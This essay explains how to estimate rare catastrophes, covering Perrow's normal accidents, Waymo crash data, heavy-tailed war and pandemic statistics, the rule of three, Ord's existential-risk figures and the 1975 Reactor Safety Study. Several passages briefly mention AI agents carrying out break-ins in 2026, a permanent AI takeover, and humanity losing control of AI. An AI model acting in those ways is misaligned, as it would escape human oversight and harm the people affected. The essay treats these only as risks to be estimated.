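In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will always have disasters, however well people run them. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't see, so several small faults will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, with too little slack or time for anyone to work out what is happening and intervene. Perrow called the resulting disasters "normal accidents" because they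 follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

His model case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which combined several faults that were unremarkable by themselves. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck. A control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

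Perrow also thought that adding safety devices could increase the danger, since each device is another part that can fail or mislead. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and accepting or improving systems with less potential for damage or greater benefits.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents explains Three Mile Island better than it explains the disasters that killed the most people. At Bhopal, the refrigeration that should have kept the tank cool was off, and the equipment for neutralising or burning escaping gas was out of service. Soviet engineers knew of a dangerous flaw in the Chernobyl reactor's design before the explosion. Perrow later judged that neither Bhopal nor Chernobyl was a normal accident in his sense. They were management failures that better-run organisations could have prevented.

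### Wealth and learning

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more hopeful in his 1980 essay *Richer Is Safer* and his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Wealthier societies can afford better buildings, hospitals and emergency services, which protect people against dangers that nobody predicted. New technologies bring risks, but people discover most of them by trial and error and then fix them. He argued that forbidding any technology until somebody proves it safe would leave people exposed to older dangers and deprive them of the wealth and knowledge that make them safer.

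Aviation data support his argument. In Barnett and Reig Torra's study, the worst-performing group of countries, which contains many of the world's poorest, had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in 2018–2022 as the best group, according to MIT News. The fall in deaths from natural disasters also fits his argument. American overdose deaths do not fit it, because the country's accident rate rose after 1992 even as the country became much richer.

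High-reliability theory explains how some organisations can learn to operate dangerous systems safely. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which had fewer serious accidents than expected for such complex systems. These organisations put safety ahead of output, trained constantly and had people check each other's work. In an emergency, the person closest to the problem could act without waiting for orders. Staff also reported small errors before they could add up to large ones.

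In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared high-reliability theory with Perrow's theory, using the record of US nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's fitted the evidence better. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to support high-reliability theory, but Sagan found many close calls. In 1979, for example, a training scenario appeared on live warning screens as a Soviet missile attack. He also found that military organisations tended to explain away their errors, partly to avoid blame.

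Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different kinds of system. People learn well from accidents that are frequent enough to study and small enough that investigators, money and a public demanding change remain afterward. US coal mining met these conditions. An explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed at least 362 miners in 1907 and led to the creation of the federal Bureau of Mines. Thousands of miners died while people learned how to prevent such explosions. Better ventilation, safer explosives and rock dust spread over the coal dust helped cut deaths from mine explosions from an average of 477 a year in 1906–1910 to fewer than three in 1991–1995, the CDC reports.

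Even in aviation, which has a strong tradition of investigation, people don't always learn all they could from accidents. IATA found that states completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 in line with their international obligations. For accidents in Africa, the share was 19%.

Trial and error doesn't work when an accident leaves no one able to correct the mistake. A very deadly engineered virus might do this, and a permanent AI takeover would. People then have to learn from near misses and smaller failures, such as the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, and hope that the large failure would happen in the same way. They also need time to apply the lesson before the technology changes again. Airlines flew similar jets for decades, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Wildavsky's argument is therefore convincing for ordinary accidents but much weaker for the catastrophes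 that concern Christiano.

### Deaths linked to AI so far

Known deaths from AI are few, and most involve cars. Lauri Tuovinen of the University of Oulu searched three public databases of AI incidents in 2025 for cases in which somebody died or could have died. The resulting survey, *Death by AI*, found more than 50 incidents with robots, but many of the robots, such as factory machines following fixed programs, had no AI. Well over 30 were crashes of cars with some self-driving ability, nearly all of them Teslas. In many of these crashes, it is unclear whether the car's Autopilot system was on.

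About 15 more incidents involved military uses, though a human operator almost always made the decision to attack. Two incidents were suicides in which people suspected conversations with a chatbot had played a part. Tuovinen's search came too early to include the lawsuits that several families brought against OpenAI later in 2025 over the suicides of relatives who had used ChatGPT.

Any total for deaths from AI depends on what counts as a cause. Some reports blame social media algorithms for radicalising terrorists or promoting dangerous stunts, and a broad enough definition would include every victim. A definition that required AI to be the only cause would include few deaths. Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car, died in Arizona in 2018 when an Uber test vehicle hit her. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the car's software detected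 her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver was looking down at a phone for most of that time.

The databases also rely on news reports and public submissions, so they are likely to miss deaths in which nobody noticed the AI's role, such as a hospital death after a flawed computer recommendation. Still, the documented deaths are a tiny fraction of the 197,000 accidental deaths in the United States in one year, and none of the incidents resembles an AI takeover. The incidents support a forecast of more crashes and harmful chatbots much better than one of global catastrophe.

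### Driverless cars

Driverless cars may be the best example so far of AI preventing accidental deaths. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven by these taxis. Waymo's researchers used police reports and state mileage data from the same areas to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over that distance. Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

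Waymo employees wrote the study, and its figure for serious injuries comes from a handful of crashes, so the true reduction could be considerably smaller. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo had also driven mainly in cities with mild weather. Still, the taxis are probably safer than the average driver, because the difference is large and appears across several types of crash.

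There is much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, and at the same rate human drivers would be involved in about two deaths over that distance. A fleet would have to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the national one. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the same calculation in 2016 and got 275 million. A fleet that has had fatal crashes needs more miles, and vehicles driven by Waymo's software have been in a few, including some in which another driver hit them.

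If driverless cars eventually cut US road deaths by 85% from their 2025 level, they would prevent about 31,000 deaths a year, which is only about 1% of all American deaths.

Driverless cars could also change how accidents happen, because thousands of vehicles share the same software. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped in the streets at once, waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do. Human drivers rarely make the same mistake at the same time. A faulty update to a national fleet could in principle cause thousands of crashes within hours, and no one could predict this from the average crash rate in normal driving.

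## Estimating disasters that have not happened yet

A technology can have a good safety record and still have a high expected death toll if most of those deaths would come from an event too rare to appear in the record. A fleet of driverless cars, for example, could run safely for years before a faulty update caused many of them to crash at once.

Accidents of all kinds kill about 3.2 million people a year worldwide, or 640 million over 200 years. If a disaster killed a tenth of the world's population once every 200 years, on average, it would kill about 820 million people over the same period.

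expected deaths per year from the disaster = 820 million ÷ 200 = 4.1 million

The disaster outweighs all the routine accidents combined. But there is a 67% chance that it won't happen during a given 79-year lifetime, and if it doesn't, people who relied on their own experience would estimate the risk at zero.

Losses like these are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the rare largest events account for much of the expected total. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) imagines that human height were heavy-tailed but still averaged 1.7 metres. In that case, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in a random order would see long runs of tiny people and badly underestimate the average until they reached a giant.

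### Why one war can outweigh all the others

Heavy tails often arise when harm causes more harm. One car crash rarely causes a second, but a person with an infection can infect several more, and a war can draw in new armies. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared battle deaths in each year of a conflict with those in the year before. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall, and without such jumps their model could not produce wars as large as the real ones. Civil wars tended to become less deadly once they were very large. Interstate wars did not show this tendency, but only 18 lasted long enough to measure. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

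Researchers often describe sizes like these with a *power law*:

chance that an event kills at least *x* people = constant ÷ *x*^*a*

An event ten times as large is then 10^*a* times as rare. If *a* is below 1, rarity grows more slowly than size, so each tenfold increase in size adds more expected deaths than the one before.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) fitted a curve of this kind to 565 wars and mass killings since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) did the same for 72 epidemics since 429 BC. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) used a separate collection of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them. It measured deaths per year as a share of the world's population instead of total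 deaths.

| Data | *a* | How many times rarer an event ten times as large is |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | 0.53 | 3.4 |
| Wars and mass killings, AD 1–2015 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.62 | 4.1 |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 (Marani and colleagues) | 0.71 | 5.1 |

All four values of *a* are below 1, which gives a power law an infinite average. The average death toll of real events can't be infinite, because no war or disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale so that the world's population corresponds to infinity, fit the curve on that scale, and convert the result back. For epidemics, this raises the average death toll from the 4.9 million in the record to about 7 million, although the median epidemic killed 76,000. For wars that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000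 people in the 2015 population, it roughly doubles the average, from 18 million to 37 million.

Álvaro Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, replied that the epidemic data don't establish a power law. A log-normal curve, which has a finite average, fits the 72 epidemics, and random samples from it look much like the real record. A power law fits equally well only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Even so, Corral's fitted curve, cut off at the world's population, has an average of about 11 million deaths per epidemic, more than twice the average in the record. The expected toll is therefore probably higher than the past average, whichever curve is right.

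Cirillo and Taleb argue that nobody should compare deaths from pandemics with deaths from car accidents or heart attacks, because pandemic deaths vary enormously while the others hardly vary. That is a good reason not to compare last year's totals. We can still compare expected deaths if the estimate includes events larger than any so far, but the answer will depend heavily on the largest events, for which we have very few data points.

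### Has war become less likely?

No two great powers have fought each other directly on a large scale since the Korean War, and many people believe that war has become less likely. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether this "long peace" could be due to chance. He counted a war as large if it was among the deadliest quarter of the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths.

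| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. He kept the real start date of each war but drew its size at random from the historical list, so that the underlying danger never changed. A period as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940 appeared in 62% of these histories. The same model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

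Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion. In their data, conflicts that killed at least five million people started 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts start at random at that rate, any given 60-year period has a 52% chance of passing without a new one.

These results don't rule out a decline in the danger, because a test can easily miss a real decline when there have been so few large wars. Clauset says only that any change can't have been dramatic. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Fagan, Knight and colleagues searched for dates when the pattern of war deaths shifted, without choosing any dates in advance, and found shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars. Their search covered civil and colonial wars as well as wars between states. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports no decline in the untransformed sizes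 of wars between 1816 and 2007, but some evidence of a decline from 1947 onwards.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to divide war deaths by the world's population. Clauset objects that this makes violence appear to decline even when wars are as large and frequent as ever, and there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. This is a fair objection to using the declining share of people killed as proof that people have become more peaceful. But a person's chance of being killed does depend on that share. The world has more than three times as many people as in 1950, so if average annual war deaths had stayed the same, the risk per person would have fallen by about two-thirds.

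### How often to expect a terrible epidemic

The 1918 flu killed about 0.57% of the world's population per year while it lasted. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic at least that intense should now occur about every 400 years, with a 95% range of 332 to 489. They estimate an interval of 59 years for epidemics at least as intense as COVID-19, which had about 2.5 million recorded deaths a year.

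They also considered a version of COVID-19 with eight times as many deaths, which some modelling suggested could have happened in certain countries without lockdowns and other restrictions. A pandemic that deadly would recur about every 209 years.

chance of living through one in 100 years = 1 − (1 − 1/209)^100 = 38%

The summary by Marani and colleagues misleadingly gives 38% as the chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19. That figure is for a pandemic with eight times as many deaths. For one with COVID-19's actual death toll, the same formula gives 82%.

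The yearly chance of a terrible epidemic has changed over time. The rate at which new epidemics appeared varied ninefold over the centuries. Marani and colleagues estimate that the average interval between epidemics like the 1918 flu was only 91 years around the time it struck, compared with 400 years at the current rate. If environmental change tripled the current rate, as some research on diseases spreading from animals suggests it could, the interval would fall to 127 years.

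In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extended the curve much further and estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would occur at least once every 12,000 years. This estimate is far less reliable than the others because the most intense epidemic in their data was the 1918 flu, and the curve may have a different shape for a disease perhaps a hundred times worse. Recorded history is also too short to check the estimate.

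### The rule of three

There is a simple way to work out how much comfort a quiet record can give. Suppose a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year, whatever happened in other years. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

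The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it gives an upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence. The figure of 270 million miles for driverless cars comes from the same rule.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, so the upper limit on the yearly chance is 3 ÷ 81, or about 3.7%. This limit is weak. At 3.7% a year, the chance of a nuclear war within a 79-year lifetime would be 95%, and the record is equally compatible with no risk at all. But the record does count against some estimates. Hodgeson's milder inputs imply about a 9% chance of a nuclear attack each year, and at that rate the chance of 81 years without one would be about one in 2,000. Hodgeson could reply that there were far fewer than nine nuclear states for much of that time.

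The rule of three gives only a ceiling. For a single estimate, people sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with the disaster and one without:

estimated yearly chance = (disasters + 1) ÷ (years + 2) = 1 ÷ 83 = 1.2%

But Laplace's rule assumes that every value of *p* from 0% to 100% was equally likely before looking at the record. Someone who began with good reasons to expect a lower risk would get a lower estimate from the same 81 years. Near misses, such as the false alarm of 1979, can also change the estimate, even though they aren't counted as wars.

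The exact upper limit is 53% a year for a technology that is four years old and 95% for one that is a year old. The shortcut is accurate only when *n* is large, and for four years it gives 75%. So four years of chatbots without a catastrophe rule out almost no serious estimate of the danger, especially as the models keep changing.

The rule also works only if people have already been exposed to the danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A *state risk*, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people live with it. A *step risk* occurs when somebody first builds or uses a dangerous invention. Until that happens, *n* is zero and the record gives no upper limit on the risk.

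### Extinction leaves nobody to record it

Anyone who checks whether humanity has died out will find that it hasn't, whether the yearly risk has been one in ten or one in a billion. Survival alone is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the available evidence depends on someone being there to observe it.

Disasters that leave most people alive distort the record much less. Imagine two equally likely histories, one peaceful and one in which a war killed a fifth of humanity. For every 100 people alive after the peaceful history, 80 are alive after the war, so a randomly chosen person has a 56% chance of having a peaceful past, only slightly more than 50%. The selection effect is therefore a poor reason to dismiss 81 years without nuclear war as evidence, unless we think such a war would have killed nearly everybody.

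Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom extended the idea to natural disasters in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). An asteroid impact or volcanic eruption large enough to have prevented humans from evolving can't appear in our recent past, even if such events are common, so estimates of the danger based on the geological record could be too low. One remedy is to use evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as craters on the Moon or extinctions of other species.

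### How likely is natural extinction?

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, note that nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. By Laplace's rule, the chance of natural extinction in the next century is then 1 ÷ 102, or at most about 1%. They conclude that if humanity becomes extinct within a century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause.

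The record of survival is actually much longer than 10,000 years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used all of it in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so they calculated how likely that would be at different levels of yearly risk:

chance of surviving 200,000 years = (1 − yearly risk)^200,000

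If the natural risk of human extinction were one in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had only a 10% chance of lasting this long. At one in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" therefore concludes that the risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. If we count the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, the probable limit drops to one in 870,000.

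This method covers every natural danger, including undiscovered ones. The selection effect could still make the figures too low, but the three researchers think this is unlikely. If natural extinctions were frequent, most people who ever asked the question would belong to species much younger than ours. Their limits also agree with how long other mammal species and earlier humans typically lasted, and fossils record those extinctions whether or not we survived.

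Humanity's long survival is better evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes than about the risk from natural pandemics. For most of the 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups and no disease could spread by plane, but they also had no vaccines. These differences could make the risk from pandemics higher or lower today than it was then.

Humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence about the risks of new technology, because nuclear weapons have existed for only about 0.04% of the history of *Homo sapiens*, and engineered viruses and advanced AI for even less. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall say that no similar guarantee can apply to risks that people create.

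### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six from all causes and one in 10,000 from natural causes alone. By these estimates, the human-made risk is well over a thousand times as large as the natural risk.

| Source | Ord's estimate per century | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Astronomical surveys and past impacts |
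| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | Long survival, fossils, geology |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement, with some evidence on its effects |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| AI that doesn't share human goals | 1 in 10 | Judgement |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | Mostly judgement |

Even the estimate of natural risk depends partly on judgment. Our species' 200,000-year record suggests that the risk of natural extinction is probably below one in 870 per century, and the longer record of the genus *Homo* lowers that limit to one in 8,700. Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 is close to the *Homo* figure, so it relies on treating earlier human species as a guide to our own. Both limits also apply only to extinction, whereas an existential catastrophe could leave survivors who never recover.

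No comparable record supports Ord's estimate of one in six. Most of that risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics, which he had to assess by weighing arguments about technologies that mostly didn't exist yet. He offered his figures as rough orders of magnitude and said each could easily be three times too high or too low.

The comparison between natural and human-made risk would hold even with much larger errors than that. If the one-in-six estimate were 100 times too high, the true total would be one in 600, still more than 16 times the natural risk. The two would be equal only if the estimate were more than a thousand times too high. The size of the total also matters, because a one-in-six chance would be among the greatest dangers anyone faces, while a one-in-600 chance over a century would be small beside ordinary illness. The data are too limited to say which figure is closer to the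 truth.

### Does every advance add danger?

In June 1955, John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, argued in the Fortune essay *Can We Survive Technology?* that technology was outgrowing the planet. Faster transport and communication had mostly let people act over larger areas, and for a long time new territory had absorbed the effects. By the 1950s, weapons could reach anywhere, and he expected that people would eventually change the whole Earth's climate. A mistake or a war would then affect everyone, while political power remained divided among separate states.

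Von Neumann didn't think banning dangerous technology would work, because the same knowledge usually has both useful and harmful applications. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He thought safety could only be relative and would depend on patient, flexible day-to-day judgement. He expected the crisis to be far worse by 1980 than any earlier one. Nuclear arsenals grew enormously by then, but the catastrophe he feared didn't happen.

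He explains why the worst possible accident has become larger, but a new technology doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe more likely. Better communication helps governments prevent wars, and new knowledge can protect people as well as threaten them.

Bostrom gave a more explicit version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls without finding a black one, but Bostrom thinks this is partly luck.

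In one example, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials. In reality, a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which only governments have managed to produce. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known it would be so difficult. If it had been easy, a few violent people in each large city might have been enough to devastate civilisation, which Bostrom defines as causing harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world economic output lasting over a decade. He doesn't claim to have shown that there is an undiscovered technology that would devastate civilisation by default.

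### The arithmetic of the urn

If every invention has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* inventions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1%, the total is about 10% after 100 inventions, 50% after 700 and 95% after 3,000. The total approaches 100% as *n* grows, however small *p* is. This makes disaster look unavoidable if progress continues.

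The result depends on *p* staying the same, and past inventions give little reason to expect that. People have made far more than 3,000 inventions without a global catastrophe, so by the rule of three the average past invention had less than a 0.1% chance of causing one. But most of those inventions were things like zips and dishwashers, which could never have ended civilisation, so their safety is little evidence about the risk from engineered viruses.

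If safety knowledge improves, *p* could fall. If the first dangerous invention has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and each later one has a chance 10% smaller than the one before, the total risk stays below 10%, even with infinitely many inventions. Some economists argue that richer societies would lower *p* this way by spending more on safety. But *p* could rise if von Neumann was right that the effects of technology are spreading further, or if dangerous tools become cheap enough for anyone to use. Bostrom's home-made bomb is dangerous mainly because so many people could build it.

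The formula also counts the danger from each invention only once. That is right for a step risk, but nuclear weapons have remained a danger every year since 1945. If inventions leave lasting risks behind, the total would continue to rise even if all research stopped.

Protective inventions change the result more than anything else. Suppose each invention has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe and a chance *s* of making everyone permanently safe from later ones. Most inventions do neither, so what matters is which of the two happens first:

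chance that a catastrophe ever happens = *p* ÷ (*p* + *s*)

If *p* and *s* are equal, the risk is 50%. If permanent safety is nine times as likely as catastrophe on each draw, the risk is 10%. It no longer approaches 100%, as long as *s* doesn't shrink toward zero.

Nobody has yet invented anything that provides permanent safety, so *s* is at least as speculative as *p*. McAleese suggests that a superintelligent AI that reliably pursued human interests could provide it by preventing every other existential risk. The same invention could be the black ball or the source of permanent safety, depending on how well its makers controlled it.

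Most protection is partial, and its value depends on which danger it reduces. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, a technique that might save millions of lives. But if Ord's estimates are right, eliminating every natural existential risk would offset only one invention that added an existential risk of one in 10,000 per century. A method for producing vaccines within weeks could reduce risk far more, because it would work against engineered viruses as well as natural ones.

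## Turning a rare catastrophe into a yearly chance of death

Ord's one in six is a probability for all of humanity over a century, while the US death rate from heart disease, about 0.2%, is one person's average risk in one year. To compare them, we need the chance of a catastrophe in a single year and the fraction of people it would kill:

a person's yearly chance of death = yearly probability of the event × fraction of people killed

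If several disasters are possible, we do this for each one and add the results. Suppose a pandemic that kills 2% of people has a 1% chance of happening this year, and a nuclear war that kills 20% has a 0.2% chance. The average person's risk of death is 0.02% from the pandemic and 0.04% from the war, for a total of 0.06%, or 600 micromorts. Adding the risks slightly overstates the total because it double-counts cases where both disasters would have killed the same person, but the error is tiny when the probabilities are this small.

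Most forecasts cover several years. A 10% chance over ten years means a 90% chance of ten quiet years in a row, so if the risk is the same every year:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − total probability)^(1 ÷ number of years) = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 1.05%

Dividing a 10% chance over ten years by ten gives 1% a year, which is close enough here. The shortcut is less accurate for high probabilities. For example, a 50% chance over ten years is 6.7% a year, but dividing by ten gives 5%.

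If a catastrophe had a 1.05% chance of happening each year and would kill everyone, it would be about five times as likely as heart disease to kill the average American this year. If it would kill only a fifth of people, the average person's risk of dying from it this year would be 0.21%, about the same as from heart disease. The fraction killed therefore matters as much as the probability, but forecasters often give only the probability.

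The formula for the yearly probability assumes a constant risk, which may be wrong for a technology that is changing quickly. Christiano's September figures for losing control of AI are 4% in the first year and 15% over three years, which implies about 6% in each of the second and third years.

The fraction killed is also an average, so it may not match any particular person's risk. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia might kill 10% of the world's population but half of all Americans, whose risk from such a war would then be five times the world average. If an event has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody, the fraction to use is again 10%.

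### Deaths or years of life

Heart disease mostly kills old people, who have fewer years left to lose. In the official life tables, 31% of newborns eventually die of it, and eliminating it would add almost four years to life expectancy. Dividing that gain by 31% gives roughly 12 years lost per death. An American killed in a catastrophe that struck all ages equally would lose about 40 years on average.

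| Cause | Deaths per 100,000 people a year | Days of life lost per person a year |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 201 | 9 |
| Catastrophe with a 10% chance over ten years that kills a fifth of people | 210 | 31 |
| The same, but it kills everyone | 1,050 | 153 |

In deaths, the catastrophe equals heart disease if it kills 19% of people. In life-years, it only has to kill about 6%.

These figures are rough. COVID-19 killed mostly old people, and a deadlier pandemic with a similar age pattern would take fewer than 40 years of life per death. The 1918 flu, however, was unusually deadly for young adults. The calculation also assumes that people who escape the catastrophe this year will live a normal lifespan. If they face a 1.05% chance of extinction every year afterwards, the loss per death falls from 40 years to about 33, which narrows the gap with heart disease a little.

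Christiano's remark is about the most likely reason people will die, so counting life-years can't confirm or refute it. Life-years lost are a better measure of how much a person stands to lose. A risk could be a less likely cause of death than heart disease and still deserve more worry, especially from young people.

### Accepted risks and the micromort

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr made an early attempt to compare the dangers of different technologies on one scale, deaths per hour of exposure. He argued that society had found acceptable balances between benefits and accidental deaths through trial and error, so past death rates should show how much risk people will tolerate. He estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as the electricity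 supply.

Starr also suggested that the death rate from disease serves as a yardstick for other risks. That rate was about one in a million per hour, and the risks of the more dangerous voluntary activities came close to it.

But people may live with a danger because they don't know about it or can't avoid it, so a high death rate doesn't prove that they have accepted the risk. Starr's method also depends on a long history of accidents and corrections, which can't exist for human extinction.

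A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, introduced the unit around 1980 so that people could weigh small risks against money and convenience. At the 2025 US traffic death rate, driving 91 miles carries a risk of about one micromort, counting pedestrians and everyone else a crash might kill. A 1.05% yearly chance of death is about 10,500 micromorts, the same risk as driving about 950,000 miles.

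Howard imagined paying somebody to swallow a pill that had a small chance of killing them painlessly. A fair price rises in proportion to the risk while the risk is tiny, then faster as the risk grows, until no amount of money would be enough. The amount people pay to avoid a few micromorts, for example by buying a safer car, is therefore a poor guide to what they would pay to avoid 10,500. Scaling it up would probably undervalue protection against a catastrophe.

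### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, the US government wanted to know how dangerous nuclear power was, but there were no deaths to count. About 50 commercial reactors were running, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, therefore calculated the risk from the ways a reactor could fail. The commission describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates both the chance of an accident and its consequences.

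Rasmussen's team drew *event trees*, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system then works. They also drew *fault trees*, which trace the failure of a safety system back to broken parts and human errors. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the event tree gives the chance of that accident. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 years.

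Adding up the paths gave a chance of about one in 20,000 per reactor per year that the core would melt. Experience alone couldn't confirm an estimate that low, because after some 200 reactor-years without a melted core, the rule of three still allowed a yearly chance as high as 1.5%, or 300 times the study's estimate. Any confidence that the chance was lower than 1.5% had to come from the trees.

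The study then compared nuclear power with familiar dangers. The yearly chance of death was one in 4,000 for car crashes, one in two million for lightning and one in five billion for accidents at 100 reactors.

It also plotted curves of frequency against deaths. Each point on a curve shows how often to expect an accident that kills at least a certain number of people. Two technologies with the same average death toll can have very different curves, because one kills a few people every year and the other kills thousands once a century. The average can be worked out from the curve. If *F*(*N*) is the expected number of accidents per year with at least *N* deaths, then:

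expected deaths per year = *F*(1) + *F*(2) + *F*(3) + …

An accident that happens once a century and kills three people adds 0.01 to each of the first three terms, which makes 0.03 deaths a year. Dividing the total by the number of people exposed gives the average person's yearly chance of death.

According to the study, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times as likely as reactors to kill large numbers of people. But this comparison included only deaths soon after an accident, because there were no comparable long-term figures for fires or dam failures. The same kind of count for Chernobyl, which had a different type of reactor, would leave out all the later cancer deaths.

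### What the reviewers found

The Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to check the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. Rasmussen's team had claimed that its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five and its death tolls to within a factor of four. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a core melting was too high or too low.

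They blamed limited data, some faulty statistics, and calculations that outsiders could hardly follow. They particularly criticized the executive summary, the part most people read, for failing to convey either the uncertainty or the full consequences of an accident.

One of the main gaps was *common-cause failure*, in which a single event disables several safety systems at once. Suppose each of two pumps fails one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail one time in a million. But if 1% of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a fire, the chance of losing both is about ten times higher. The study also had errors in the other direction. Lewis and colleagues thought a major reason it might have overestimated the risk was that it couldn't quantify people's ability to improvise in an emergency.

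Understating the uncertainty can also make the average risk too low. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the yearly chance of an accident is one in 100,000 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really one in 1,000:

average chance = 0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 = about 1 in 9,200

That is 11 times the value the engineer thinks most likely, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely possibility. The same thing happens with estimates of AI risk, where the plausible values are even further apart.

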